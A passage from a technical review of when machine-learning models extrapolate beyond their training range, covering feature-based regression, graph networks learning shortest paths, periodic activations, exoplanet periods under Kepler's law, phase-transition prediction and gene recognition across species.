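| MLP, transformed | 0.3% | 83.3% | 16.9% |

On raw inputs, linear regression extrapolates worse than the MLP on two of the three targets, so it has no general advantage at extrapolation. The transformed features help the MLP greatly on sine, moderately on mass-action kinetics and hardly at all on the parabola. Only linear regression with the transformed features has a low error on all three.

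### Whether the features contain the answer

A natural objection is that a model given sin x can easily predict sin x, since OLS only has to find a coefficient of 1 for sin x and 0 for cos x. On this view, the perfect score shows that someone knew the answer and provides almost no evidence about learning from data.

For the sine test, this objection is largely correct. Even if the amplitude and phase had to be learned from the data, the experimenter would still have supplied the period, which is the hardest part to learn. In the test with 100 seeds, Aguilar and colleagues also trained networks that had to adjust their own frequencies, starting from random values in a deliberately wide, poorly matched range of 0.1 to 10. The root-mean-square error averaged 0.736, slightly worse than the 0.707 for always predicting zero. Its standard deviation across seeds was 0.492, so some starts evidently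 worked much better than others.

In the parabola and mass-action tests, the regression has to learn more from the data. The feature log x suits every power law, including 1/x and x¹⁰, so the exponent and the multiplier must be estimated from 150 noisy observations. Similarly, the product x₁x₂ contains no information about the values of F, B and R. OLS learned these numbers from the training range accurately enough to predict well outside it.

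This reply is right, but accepting it means granting that the person who chose the features supplied the form of the law, and the data supplied two or three constants. Extrapolating from x = 2 to x = 10 depends on that form. This is consistent with Aguilar and colleagues' thesis that the modeller has to supply this knowledge in some way.

The MLP received exactly the same features as OLS and, on the parabola, fitted the training range about as well, but it still failed outside that range. The features are therefore sufficient for extrapolation only when the model continues in a straight line.

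Aguilar and colleagues also ran a test in which the MLP did better than OLS. The target was sin x · cos 2x, with training inputs from −π to π and test inputs from 2π to 4π. Both models received sin x, cos x, sin 2x and cos 2x as features. The target equals (sin 3x − sin x)/2, and none of the four features supplies sin 3x. OLS had an out-of-range error of about 82%, which is exactly the error from omitting that term. The MLP's error was 2.5%, because it could build the missing term from the features it had, for instance as 3 sin x − 4 sin³x. The features supplied only the fact that the target repeats every 2π, and the network learned the rest from the data.

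In an experiment by Xu and colleagues on bodies moving under gravity, networks extrapolated better to new masses and distances when they received a force-like term calculated from the masses and positions they already had. Xu and colleagues point out that this term adds no new measurements. The same is true of any feature map, but each one does add an assumption about how the target depends on the inputs.

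### Targets that obey their formula exactly

The researchers chose targets that were already known to become linear with the right features, so these tests cannot show how often a scientist with unfamiliar measurements would find such features. Testing randomly chosen targets would not settle this either, because the functions scientists study are not random, and in some fields theory suggests the right form before anyone collects data.

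Synthetic targets also follow their formulas exactly at any distance, which real systems rarely do. Suppose the true wave is sin 1.01x and the modeller uses sin x and cos x as features. Between −π and π, sin x alone is off by at most about 0.03, less than a third of a noise level of 0.1. Fifty periods later, the two waves are half a period out of step, and the prediction has the wrong sign almost everywhere.

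## Networks that extrapolate when the right nonlinearity is built in

OLS could extrapolate the parabola because its features already included the nonlinear part of the target, which left only a linear function to learn. Similarly, if fixed parts of a neural network supply the nonlinear operations, the trained parts need to learn only linear functions. ReLU networks can extrapolate those under conditions that Xu and colleagues worked out.

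### Linear targets and missing directions

Their Theorem 2 covers a network with a single hidden layer, trained in the NTK regime on noise-free targets of the form β·x, a weighted sum of the inputs. The training inputs must come from a region with a connected part that meets every ray from the origin, as a cube or sphere centred on the origin does. Under these conditions, the network's prediction converges to β·x at every input, however distant, as the number of training examples grows.

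The training data must cover every direction because of how ReLU units activate. The units in the proof have no bias term, so a unit with weights w is active at x when w·x is positive, and is then inactive at −x. The inputs x and −x therefore share no active units, and in the NTK regime training on one leaves the prediction at the other unchanged. For example, if the target is y = x and all the training inputs are positive, an infinitely wide network of this kind learns y = x for positive inputs but predicts zero for every negative one.

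OLS needs much less. Without a constant term, it recovers β from any d linearly independent examples. For y = x, one example with x ≠ 0 is enough. Xu and colleagues proved that the network recovers the function exactly from 2d examples whose inputs are d perpendicular vectors of equal length and their negatives. They checked this by computing an infinitely wide network's predictions for 100 such training sets, each randomly rotated, and the test error was zero to machine precision.

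Ordinary networks also need this coverage. In tests by Xu and colleagues, networks trained on data in every direction within 5 or 10 of the origin extrapolated linear targets accurately out to 20 or 50. They often extrapolated poorly when the training data fixed one input or restricted the sign of some inputs.

In theory, one-sided data are easy to fix by centring, unless an input never varies. If all inputs lie between 5 and 10, subtracting 7.5 from each puts them on both sides of the origin, and shifting the outputs so that the target is zero there restores the theorem's conditions. The same method works for the logarithms of inputs between 1 and 2. A wide ReLU network trained on centred logarithms might therefore have extrapolated the parabola much better than the tanh network did, although the theorem does not cover noisy data.

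### Leaving only linear steps to the network

Xu and colleagues built on this theorem to propose linear algorithmic alignment, a hypothesis about networks in which fixed operations, such as sums or minima, join several MLPs. They hypothesized that if such a network would compute the target with each MLP replaced by a suitable linear function, then gradient descent can learn the target, even outside the training range, from some suitable training set. An earlier version, meant for interpolation, required only that each MLP's step be easy to learn.

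Most of the evidence comes from graph neural networks (GNNs). A graph is a set of nodes with edges between some of them, and a GNN stores a list of numbers for each node. In each round, for each neighbour of a node, an MLP takes as input the numbers for the node, the neighbour and the edge between them. A fixed operation then combines the MLP's outputs for all the neighbours into the node's new numbers. Since a GNN applies the same MLPs to every node, it can train on small graphs and run on larger ones.

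Xu and colleagues proved the hypothesis for one simple task, finding the maximum degree of a graph, which is the largest number of neighbours that any node has. Counting neighbours requires only a sum, so the maximum is the one nonlinear step. They showed that a GNN with sums throughout does not extrapolate, because an MLP would have to learn the maximum. If the last step takes a maximum instead, an infinitely wide GNN learns the task exactly, provided that the training graphs are varied enough. This condition uses a vector of four numbers for each graph, made up of the largest degree, the smallest degree, and each of these multiplied by the number of nodes that have it. The vectors for the training graphs must span all four dimensions. Cycles alone don't meet the condition, because every node in a cycle has two neighbours, so a cycle of n nodes has the vector (2, 2, 2n, 2n), and such vectors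 span only two dimensions.

In the experiments, training graphs had 20 to 30 nodes and test graphs had 50 to 100. GNNs with a built-in maximum extrapolated well after training on trees, random graphs or complete graphs (where an edge joins every pair of nodes). They did worse after training on cycles, ladders or graphs whose nodes all have four neighbours. Xu and colleagues present this as the pattern their theorem predicts, but complete graphs do not fit the prediction. Every node in a complete graph with n nodes has n − 1 neighbours, so the lists for complete graphs also span only two dimensions. The condition is evidently sufficient but not necessary. In practice, it may be enough for the largest degree to vary between training graphs, as it does for complete graphs but not for cycles.

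### Shortest paths

The best-studied case is the Bellman–Ford algorithm, which finds the shortest distance from a source node to every other node. It starts with zero at the source and a very large number everywhere else. In each step, it replaces the distance of each node u by

min over neighbours v of (distance of v + length of the edge from v to u).

If u has neighbours at distances 3 and 4, with edges of length 5 and 1, its new distance is the smaller of 8 and 5. A GNN that takes the minimum of the results from a node's neighbours has the same form, so its MLP only has to learn the addition.

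A GNN that sums the results would have to recover the minimum from the sum. It could approximate the minimum by summing exp(−cz) over the candidate distances z, for some large c, and multiplying the logarithm of that sum by −1/c. But an MLP can approximate exponentials and logarithms only inside the training range.

Xu and colleagues trained both kinds of GNN on graphs of 20 to 40 nodes with edge lengths between 1 and 5. The test graphs had 50 to 70 nodes and edge lengths up to 10. The shortest paths had at most three edges in both training and testing, so the larger graphs did not require a longer computation. Taking the minimum made little difference to in-range error but greatly reduced out-of-range error. Training on very sparse or very dense graphs gave worse results than training on graphs in between.

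In *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*, Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025) replaced the hypothesis with a guarantee for this algorithm. Their loss is the mean absolute error plus a penalty for every nonzero weight. They proved that if a minimum-taking GNN's loss is within ε of the lowest possible value, it computes every distance with a relative error of at most Mε, where M is the number of reachable nodes in the training set. This holds for graphs of any size, as long as the edge lengths sum to less than the large number used to mark unreachable nodes.

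The proof works by counting weights. A GNN with L layers and m-layer MLPs can run K steps of Bellman–Ford exactly with mL + mK + K nonzero weights. Nerem and colleagues designed the training graphs so that no network with fewer nonzero weights could fit them. A network close to the minimum loss therefore has no spare weights that could change its output on other graphs. Without the penalty, such weights could remain, much as training can leave a ReLU unit unchanged when it bends outside the training range.

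In their experiments, Nerem and colleagues penalised the sum of the weights' absolute values (an L1 penalty) because gradient descent cannot directly minimise the number of nonzero weights. They trained a two-layer GNN on two steps of the algorithm, using a few very small graphs, and tested it on graphs of up to 200 nodes. The relative error was 0.006 with the penalty and 0.288 without it.

On sparser random graphs of 1,000 nodes, the error over two steps was 0.0035 with the penalty and 0.018 without it. Running each network three times in a row, for six steps, gave errors of 0.0041 with the penalty and 0.095 without it. On these graphs, the built-in minimum alone kept the error to about 2% over two steps, but the penalty was needed to keep errors from building up over longer computations.

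He, Jenne and colleagues (2026), in *MINAR*, examined a GNN trained this way and identified ten of its 18,240 connections that carried out the algorithm. The counting argument predicts the same number for two layers, two steps and two-layer MLPs. With only these ten connections, the network had a test error of 0.055, slightly below the full network's 0.058. Removing them from the full network raised the error to about 21,900. This is strong evidence that the network had learned the algorithm itself rather than another function that happened to match it on the test graphs.

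Wittig, Vasileiou and colleagues (2026), in *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?*, extended the guarantees to minimum spanning trees and to problems such as packing a knapsack. For Bellman–Ford, they also used a smaller training set and a penalty that gradient descent can minimise. Their general method defines a distance between graphs under which every graph, however large, lies within some radius r of a training graph. If neither the network nor the target can change faster than a known rate B, the error on any graph is at most 2Br plus the error on the nearest training graph. This turns extrapolation into interpolation, as sine and cosine features do for a periodic target. Wittig and colleagues also proved that standard GNNs cannot learn some other algorithms.

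Results for other algorithms are mixed. *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort* (2026) reports that a design by Rodionov and Prokhorenkova, which restricts node states to discrete values, achieved perfect out-of-range performance on several graph algorithms. He and colleagues trained a single GNN to run seven algorithms, with a built-in maximum for all seven. Its test accuracy was 98% for breadth-first search, 83% for Bellman–Ford and only 36% for depth-first search. Depth-first search visits nodes one at a time, so it may be a poor fit for a network that updates all of them at once.

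### Bodies under gravity

The built-in nonlinearity can also sit in the inputs, like the force-like term in the gravity experiment mentioned earlier. There, Xu and colleagues trained GNNs to predict the velocities of three bodies a moment later from their masses, positions and velocities. For bodies u and v, they then added the edge feature

m_v(x_v − x_u) / ‖x_v − x_u‖³,

where m_v is the mass of v and the x's are positions. The cube in the denominator offsets the length of the vector on top, so the feature's size falls with the square of the distance, as gravity does. The new velocity of u is approximately its old velocity plus a constant times the sum of these features, which leaves only linear functions to learn.

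All the bodies were at least 30 metres apart in training. One test set had distances of 1 to 20 metres, and another had masses up to twice as large as those in training. The edge feature reduced the error on both. For the same mass, this feature is 900 times as large at 1 metre as at 30 metres. The transformed inputs were therefore still far outside the training range, and the network had to extrapolate linearly.

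With this feature, OLS would need to estimate only two coefficients, one for the old velocity and one for the sum. The GNN did not have to learn anything nonlinear, so the experiment supports the hypothesis but gives no reason to prefer the GNN to OLS. The shortest-path task gives a better reason to use a GNN, because the network applies the minimum to distances it computed in earlier rounds, and no fixed feature of the raw inputs supplies those distances.

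### Periodic and quadratic activation functions

A designer can also build an assumption into every unit through the activation function. *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It* proposed one called Snake,

x + sin²(ax)/a,

where a sets the frequency of the ripple. A pure sine makes a poor activation function because it rises and falls, which gives the training loss many local minima. Snake never falls, since its slope is 1 + sin(2ax).

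A Snake network can still produce periodic functions, because adding a unit with input x to one with input −x cancels the linear terms and leaves the wave 2sin²(ax)/a. The paper proves that a wide enough Snake network can approximate any continuous periodic function with a piecewise continuous slope over the whole real line. It calls this a universal extrapolation theorem, but like the universal approximation theorem, it shows only that suitable weights exist. In the paper's test on a sine function, with a = 10, the network continued the wave with the right frequency but a slightly wrong amplitude.

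*Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks* (Belcak and Wattenhofer, 2022) found that Snake networks consistently failed to extrapolate periodic signals, whether a was fixed or trainable. During training, the networks tended to raise the frequency and fit the data with units that were nearly straight lines. Raising a flattens the ripple, whose height is 1/a, so at a = 50 a unit never differs from a straight line by more than 0.02.

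In their simplest test, they trained a single Snake unit to fit a signal generated by another Snake unit with a = 1. The trainable a started between 0.7 and 1.3. Only a small minority of runs found the correct value, and the rest settled in nearby local minima. Over a training interval of length 10π, an error of 0.1 in a puts the network's ripple a full period out of step with the signal's by the far end. A small correction to a then improves the fit in some places and worsens it in others.

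The best results in Belcak and Wattenhofer's comparison came from training a population of small networks, each with its own guess p at the period. Each network received the remainder of x after division by p, and the algorithm bred new guesses from the networks with the lowest validation loss. Like sine and cosine, the remainder repeats at a fixed interval. The method therefore succeeds by searching for a feature map, so that the networks only have to interpolate.

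Even the correct nonlinearity can hurt extrapolation if a network applies it in too many layers. Xu and colleagues used x² as the activation function and trained networks on quadratic targets between −1 and 1. Networks with one hidden layer extrapolated well up to 5, but networks with three hidden layers did not. One layer of squares gives a polynomial of degree 2, while three can give degree 8. If training leaves a small term such as 0.001x⁸, it changes the output by at most 0.001 inside the training range but by about 391 at x = 5, where x² is only 25.

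Xu and colleagues also reported that networks with cosine units extrapolated well on cosine targets. But these networks were hard to train, and the results include only those whose mean relative error on the training data was below 1.

### Arithmetic units

*Neural Arithmetic Logic Units* proposed a layer, the NALU, that puts the idea of log–log regression inside a network. One path computes an ordinary weighted sum, and the other computes

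exp(w₁ log(|x₁| + ε) + w₂ log(|x₂| + ε)),

where ε is a small constant that avoids the logarithm of zero. Weights of 1 and 1 give the product of the inputs, and weights of 1 and −1 give their quotient. The layer computes each weight as a tanh multiplied by a sigmoid, which favours values near −1, 0 and 1. A trainable gate then mixes the two paths.

The absolute values lose the inputs' signs, so −2 times 3 comes out as 6. *Neural Power Units* (2020) avoids this by using complex numbers. The complex logarithm of −2 is log 2 + πi, and the exponential turns πi back into a factor of −1.

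Training has been a more persistent problem. In the original paper's tests with recurrent networks, which read their inputs one after another, no model extrapolated division. Madsen and Johansen (2019), in *Measuring Arithmetic Extrapolation Performance*, counted how often training reached a correct solution, because an average error is hard to interpret when some runs succeed and others fail. Across 4,800 experiments, they found that arithmetic was difficult to learn consistently, especially multiplication.

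*Neural Arithmetic Units* (2020) introduced separate units for addition and multiplication that converged more often. It also concluded that division is impractical to learn because of the singularity at zero, and that a network cannot consistently learn a gate between adding and multiplying. With these units, a person still has to choose the operation in advance, as in regression.

### Networks of mixed depth

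Dakhmouche and Gorji tried to avoid choosing a particular nonlinearity. They argue that a standard network repeats one kind of building block too often, and that components satisfying different differential equations would extrapolate better. Their network sums sigmoid subnetworks of different depths. The table gives mean squared errors outside the training range, averaged over several test intervals.

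| Target | Standard network | Mixed depths | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sine | 1.172 | 0.082 | down 93% |
| Complex periodic | 1.592 | 0.416 | down 74% |
| Quadratic | 0.218 | 0.149 | down 32% |
| Tanh | 0.0018 | 0.0076 | up 322% |

The improvement on sine is large, since always predicting zero would give an error of 0.5 over a full period. But a sum of sigmoid networks still levels off far from the data, by the argument Dakhmouche and Gorji apply to a single network, so it must eventually stop following the sine wave. On the tanh target, where levelling off is correct, the new network's error was four times as large.

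They also tested both networks on electricity data, averaging over three runs. The mixed network reduced the error from 15.0 to 11.5 on the shortest test interval, but only from 12.2 to 12.0 on the longest. This suggests the benefit fades with distance. The results do not show that varied differential equations are the cause of the improvement, because varying the depths also changes how the network trains.

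### Whether a model must match the mechanism

To explain these successes and failures, Rocha and colleagues propose that a model extrapolates only if it computes a structure equivalent to the one that generated the data. This requires that the model can represent the target exactly and that the data distinguish the target from the other functions the model can represent. For ReLU networks, they take the second condition to mean that every bend in the target lies inside the training range.

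The target |x| meets both conditions if the data include both sides of zero, and Rocha and colleagues report that ReLU networks extrapolate it with essentially no error. They contrast it with a sawtooth wave that has fifty teeth. A ReLU network can represent all fifty, but training data that cover only three don't determine where the bends of the other 47 should go. A regression whose features repeat with the right period could continue the wave from a single tooth, because those features determine where the bends go.

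The two conditions do not guarantee success. The target y = x has no bends, yet the networks of Xu and colleagues often failed on linear targets when the training inputs were all positive. A network can bend where there are no data. Even for |x|, extrapolation worked only with some settings. Success therefore also depends on which function training selects among those that fit the data. For shortest paths, the sparsity penalty controls this selection.

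The claim that a matching, or "equivalent", structure is necessary is true by definition for any error-free model if "equivalent" means giving the same output at every input. The claim is false if the model must also carry out the same steps, since exp(2 log x) and x·x compute the same function for positive x in different ways. Rocha and colleagues stress that they mean exactness, not accuracy. They accept, for example, that a saturating network can have a small error on a target that levels off without having learned anything about that region.

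The claim is easier to test if it is about accuracy, with a tolerance and a distance fixed in advance. It then fails over short distances. Demanet and Townsend's polynomials do not have the structure of 1/(1 + x²), but when fitted to samples between −1 and 1 that are accurate to one part in a million, they predict the function at x = 1.1 with an error of about 0.001.

A result from He and colleagues comes closer to a counterexample at larger distances. They trained a GNN jointly on shortest paths and on whether the source could reach each node within two steps. It was 100% accurate on the second task, even on test graphs far larger than the training graphs. They found that the network inferred reachability from distance rather than through a separate search. It multiplied its internal value for the distance by −0.29, added 2.65, and classified the node as reachable if the result was positive.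 This shortcut should fail on graphs with longer edges, because it classifies a reachable node as unreachable once the internal value exceeds about 9.

A network would be stronger evidence against Rocha and colleagues if researchers examined it in the same way and found that it used a different method from the one that generated the data, yet its errors stayed small at ten or a hundred times the training range. The target would have to keep changing over that distance, because even a constant prediction can do well on a target that levels off.

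## Tests on scientific measurements and simulations

The further a planet is from its star, the longer it takes to complete an orbit, so no constant prediction can stay accurate for long. Kepler's third law gives the period as

P = a^1.5 / M^0.5,

where P is in years, M is the star's mass in units of the Sun's, and a is half the long axis of the orbit in astronomical units (AU). One AU is the average distance between the Earth and the Sun. This version ignores the planet's own mass, which is usually tiny compared with the star's. In logarithms, the law becomes

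log P = 1.5 log a − 0.5 log M,

so log a and log M are linearising features if the label is log P. Physicists thus know the right features in advance, but the recorded values contain errors, and the planets are wherever astronomers happened to find them.

### Planets more than half an AU from their star

From a copy of NASA's catalogue listing 6,158 planets outside the Solar System, Aguilar and colleagues kept the 2,362 that orbit within 20 AU and have recorded values for the period, the distance, and the star's mass, radius and temperature. They trained the models on the 1,881 planets closer than 0.5 AU and tested them on predicting the periods of the other 481. Around a star like the Sun, the period is 129 days at 0.5 AU and 89 years at 20 AU.

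The table shows normalised errors in per cent for nine sets of inputs. R and T are the star's radius and temperature.

| Inputs | OLS, in range | OLS, out of range | MLP, in range | MLP, out of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| log a, log M | 4.2 | 3.8 | 4.4 | 60.9 |
| log a, log M, log R, log T | 4.3 | 4.4 | 5.5 | 56.7 |
| log a, M | 7.6 | 14.1 | 4.7 | 58.2 |
| log a, log R | 8.4 | 16.3 | 6.4 | 56.1 |
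| log a, log T | 9.2 | 17.3 | 10.9 | 66.1 |
| log a | 16.4 | 21.2 | 15.9 | 75.0 |
| a, M | 26.0 | 63.1 | 6.9 | 79.0 |
| a | 28.3 | 63.5 | 18.2 | 85.8 |
| a, log M | 83.1 | over 9,999 | 12.3 | 86.1 |

With log a and log M as inputs, the two models fit the nearby planets about equally well, but only OLS predicts the distant ones. Its fitted exponents are 1.493 for distance and −0.493 for mass, close to the theoretical 1.5 and −0.5. Scaling a period from 0.1 to 20 AU with an exponent of 1.493 instead of 1.5 makes it 3.6% too short. Both fitted exponents are slightly too close to zero, and random errors in the inputs tend to shrink regression coefficients in this way.

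The network has the same five tanh layers as in the parabola test, and its errors are about what we would expect if its predictions level off. If all its predictions on raw inputs are too short, an error of 79.0% means they average 21% of the true mean. As with the parabola, a ReLU network on the logarithms might have done better. Even so, OLS given only the distance, with no information about the star, has about a third of the error of the network given both correct features.

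The rows are sorted by OLS's in-range error, and its out-of-range error follows the same order. Anyone who tried all nine sets of inputs could therefore have found the best one for OLS from the nearby planets alone. This was not possible for sine and its Taylor polynomial, which are almost identical in the training range. Many known planets orbit at a few hundredths of an AU, so the training data cover more than a factor of ten in distance, compared with a factor of two for the parabola. This wider range helps because it makes a straight line in the wrong variables fit visibly worse.

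The ranking does not hold for more flexible models. Aguilar and colleagues also used SINDy, a method that fits a sparse combination of terms from a library of candidates. Given log a and M, it kept five terms, so it must have included powers or products of the inputs. Its in-range error was 5.3%, compared with 7.6% for OLS on the same inputs, but its out-of-range error exceeded 9,999%. A small extra term in log P can cause an enormous error when the prediction is converted back to years. Given log a and log M, SINDy kept only two terms and had the lowest out-of-range error of any model, at 2.1%.

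### Distances that may come from Kepler's law

Astronomers find most planets by watching a star dim at regular intervals or wobble. Either method gives the planet's period directly, and astronomers often calculate its distance from the star using the period, the star's mass and Kepler's third law. If every distance in the catalogue came from this calculation, the regression would only recover a formula that astronomers had already applied.

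The NASA Exoplanet Archive itself does not seem to introduce this circularity. Its *About the Planetary Systems Composite Planet Data Table* lists four quantities that the archive calculates when no published value exists: a planet's radius, mass and density, and a star's luminosity. Distance is not among them, and the archive's column definitions show that each distance has a reference to a publication. *How the Predicted Observables for Exoplanets are Calculated* does include Kepler's law, but it describes a separate product, in which periods are calculated from distances.

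The publications behind the catalogue can still be circular if they give distances calculated from the periods. For example, KnuthLab's *Exoplanet Catalogue* gives a distance for the planet HAT-P-7b that was estimated from the accepted period and the laboratory's own estimate of the star's mass. This is only one planet in a different catalogue, so it doesn't show how common the practice is among these 2,362 planets.

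The scatter in the data does not show whether the distances were measured independently or calculated from period and mass. If astronomers had calculated every distance from the listed period and mass, OLS would fit almost perfectly, but its in-range error is 4.2%. Independent measurements could explain this error, since astronomers can use the shape of a star's dimming to find the size of the orbit relative to the star. Mixed sources could also explain it, because the archive's composite table fills gaps with values from other publications. A distance calculated with one estimate of the star's mass can therefore appear beside a different estimate.

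If the data were circular, the exponents 1.493 and −0.493 would not be a rediscovery of Kepler's law from independent measurements. Circularity would affect the comparison between models less, because the MLP was given the same data as OLS and still failed. The test would be closer to a controlled experiment with a known formula and a realistic spread of inputs.

### Predicting the other side of a phase transition

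Regression on approximate features can also extrapolate, at least over short distances. *Extrapolation across Phase Transitions with Polynomial and Kernel Regression* tested this on five systems whose behaviour changes sharply at a critical point. In each case, the test region borders the training range and extends across the critical point.

| System | Quantity predicted | Training range | Test range | Critical point |
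|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heisenberg magnet | Free energy | Temperature 2 to 3 | 1 to 2 | 1.5 |
| Flory–Huggins mixture | Free energy | Temperature 1.5 to 2.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 1 |
| Polaron | Energy | Coupling 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.6 to 1.0 | 0.684 |
| Rayleigh–Bénard fluid | Temperature | Rayleigh number 1,500 to 7,500 | 300 to 1,500 | 776 |
| Superconductor | Light-driven electron emission | 95 to 150 K | 65 to 95 K | About 90 K |

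Every system also has a second input, such as the magnet's magnetisation or the height within the fluid. A polaron is an electron together with the distortion it causes in a crystal, and the Rayleigh number measures how strongly the fluid is heated from below. The magnet and the mixture have explicit formulas, the polaron and fluid data come from simulations, and only the superconductor data are laboratory measurements.

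Predicting a new phase from an old one may sound impossible, but the predicted quantity can be smooth even where the system's behaviour changes sharply. For the magnet, the free energy at temperature T and magnetisation m is

f(T, m) = (1 − 1.5/T)·m²/2 + (1.5/T)³·m⁴/12 + 0.01,

and the magnet settles at the m with the lowest free energy. Above T = 1.5 the coefficient of m² is positive, so the minimum is at m = 0. Below 1.5 the coefficient is negative, and two minima appear on either side of zero. At T = 1 they are at m = ±0.67. The coefficient itself passes smoothly through zero, so a model that continues it correctly will predict the magnetised phase without having seen it.

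This formula is a polynomial in m but not in T, because it contains 1/T and 1/T³. The paper's polynomials can therefore only approximate it, although the paper counts it as the one target they can express exactly. Demanet and Townsend's result for smooth functions gives a rough estimate of how far the approximation extends. Since the formula becomes infinite only at T = 0, a fit trained on T between 2 and 3 should keep about 43% of its correct digits at the transition and 23% at T = 1.

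### Results for the five systems

The paper compared polynomial regression, regression on random Fourier features, a Gaussian process and an MLP. The first two used a small penalty on the coefficients. A Gaussian process predicts by combining the training outputs according to a kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are. Each run used 2,000 training points, a fifth of them held out for validation, and the researchers averaged the results over five runs.

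Their relative error is the mean absolute error divided by the standard deviation of the target in the test region. A model that always predicts the target's average in that region has a relative error of at most 100%. The table gives this error as a percentage, with the percentage error in locating the critical point in brackets. The superconductor has no bracketed figures because the transition affects the measured peak but is not defined by it.

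| System | Polynomial | Random Fourier features | Gaussian process | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heisenberg magnet | 7.8 (4.7) | 6.5 (1.6) | 5.5 (1.3) | 28.8 (15.7) |
| Flory–Huggins mixture | 2.4 (3.7) | 1.7 (2.6) | 0.0 (0.4) | 36.5 (34.2) |
| Polaron | 3.5 (0.7) | 3.1 (0.4) | 2.3 (0.9) | 39.5 (14.9) |
| Rayleigh–Bénard fluid | 11.2 (5.0) | 16.1 (2.9) | 13.5 (2.1) | 9.8 (10.8) |
| Superconductor | 11.9 | 12.0 | 5.4 | 23.1 |

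Regression did better on four of the systems. The gap was smallest for the superconductor, where the MLP's error was about twice that of polynomial regression. For the mixture and the polaron, the MLP's error was more than ten times that of regression. The extrapolations were also short. The magnet's test region, for example, extends only one training width beyond the data, and half of it is still above the critical temperature, so the averages include the easier predictions just outside the training range.

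The Gaussian process also estimates the uncertainty of its predictions. This estimate was accurate inside the training region. Beyond the transition, it rose where the errors rose, but it underestimated the squared error by a factor of about ten for the magnet and five for the superconductor.

The mixture is the most revealing failure of the MLP. Its free energy is

f(T, x) = T·[x log x + (1 − x) log(1 − x)] + 2x(1 − x),

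where x is the share of one component. For any fixed x, this is a straight line in T. A network that fitted the training region closely and continued in a straight line could have predicted the other phase well. But the researchers' selection procedure chose a tanh network, which levels off instead. The large error therefore says more about that choice than about MLPs in general.

The paper also attributes the failures of GELU networks to their nearly linear behaviour far from the data. That explanation is incomplete, because all of the paper's MLPs include layer normalisation, which can make GELU networks level off too. The MLPs also have skip connections, which pass a layer's input directly to later layers and could carry a linear trend around the normalisation. The paper does not describe exactly how the normalisation and skip connections are arranged, so it is hard to predict from the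 architecture how the networks extrapolate.

### A good temperature profile with a misplaced transition

Below the critical Rayleigh number, the heated fluid stays still and heat passes through it by conduction. Its temperature then falls linearly with height z, as T = 1 − z, however weak the heating. Above the critical number, the fluid circulates and evens out the temperature in the middle.

The models trained on the circulating fluid and had to predict what happens as the heating weakens. The MLP's predictions levelled off at a profile fairly close to 1 − z, and the remaining difference added little to its average error.

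Locating the transition depends on that small difference. The researchers measured circulation by

Φ = √(average over z of (T − (1 − z))²),

which is zero in still fluid and grows once circulation starts. To find the critical point, a model has to show where Φ begins to rise. If the predicted profile barely changes with the heating, neither does Φ, whether it stays at zero or slightly above it. The network therefore gives no clear sign of the transition.

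The percentages in the table understate the MLP's error because they refer to the base-10 logarithm of the Rayleigh number. That logarithm is 2.89 at the transition, so an error of 10.8% is 0.31, which means the MLP misplaces the critical Rayleigh number by a factor of about two. The factor is 1.4 for polynomial regression and 1.15 for the Gaussian process. The MLP is slightly the best of the four models at predicting the temperature in the fluid, but the worst at predicting when circulation starts.

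### Networks with part of the physics built in

Four other neural designs were tested on the magnet and the superconductor. One received sines and cosines of the inputs at random frequencies, and another, SIREN, used a sine as its activation function. A third, a physics-informed network, had an extra penalty for breaking known rules, such as the magnet's symmetry between m and −m. On the magnet, these three had relative errors of 118%, 168% and 117%, compared with 28.8% for the ordinary MLP. Periodic features do not help when the target is not periodic, and enforcing symmetry does not ensure that the surface has two minima.

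The fourth design, a "gray-box" model, had the most physics built in. For the magnet, it used the form

a(T)·m² + b(T)·m⁴ + c(T),

and small networks had to learn only the three coefficients. Its error on the magnet was 22.1%, the lowest of the neural models, but it also missed the new phase. Two minima appear only if a(T) becomes negative, and the network's a(T) never did.

The true coefficient is a(T) = (1 − 1.5/T)/2, which equals 0.125 at T = 2 and has a slope of 0.1875 there. The tangent line at that point reaches zero at T = 1.33, so even a network that continued in a straight line would have predicted the magnetised phase, though with a critical temperature 11% too low. The learned coefficient must have flattened instead. As in the parabola test with log features, supplying the correct form for part of the problem did not help the network extrapolate the rest. The gray-box model had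 an error of 141% on the superconductor, where it assumed a single peak on a sloping background.

### Recognising genes in other species

Domain knowledge can also help deep networks on problems that no simple linear formula solves. Aguilar and colleagues trained small transformers, a type of network for sequences, to tell whether a stretch of 300 DNA letters came from a protein-coding region. They trained the networks on DNA from baker's yeast and tested them on DNA from yeast and five other organisms. The six organisms differ in GC content, the percentage of DNA letters that are G or C.

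Coding DNA consists of three-letter codons, which give it a statistical pattern with a period of three letters. Stop codons, the three codons that end a protein, are rare within it. One version of the network received the strength of the three-letter pattern in its internal features. A fuller version also received the strength of the pattern in the DNA itself, counts of the stop codons, and the frequencies of the amino acids that the codons would encode.

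The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model scores a random coding stretch above a random non-coding one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The standard network learned its own representation of each letter's position.

| Organism | GC content | Standard network | With codon rhythm | With all DNA features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baker's yeast (training species) | 38% | 0.745 | 0.903 | 0.962 |
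| Malaria parasite | 19% | 0.606 | 0.905 | 0.960 |
| Fission yeast | 36% | 0.823 | 0.917 | 0.953 |
| *Bacillus subtilis* | 44% | 0.667 | 0.891 | 0.926 |
| *Escherichia coli* | 50% | 0.599 | 0.783 | 0.839 |
| Tuberculosis bacterium | 65% | 0.459 | 0.718 | 0.750 |

The features improved the results on every organism, including yeast, the training species. Averaged over the five new organisms, the AUC was 0.631 for the standard network and 0.886 for the fullest version, a difference of 0.255. The difference on yeast was already 0.217, so most of the advantage existed before any change of species. In the tests on sine and the parabola, by contrast, the features left the in-range error almost unchanged. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the features describe coding DNA well, but weaker evidence that they improve extrapolation. It did not include a linear model on the same features,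 so the transformer's contribution is unknown.

The fullest version did worst on the organisms with the highest GC content, perhaps partly because the stop codons (TAA, TAG and TGA) contain mostly A and T. In random DNA, 100 codons would include about 6.6 stop codons at yeast's GC content but only about 2.5 at that of the tuberculosis bacterium. A lack of stop codons is therefore weaker evidence that a stretch of the bacterium's DNA codes for protein, even though the genetic code is the same.

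### Tumour images from another hospital

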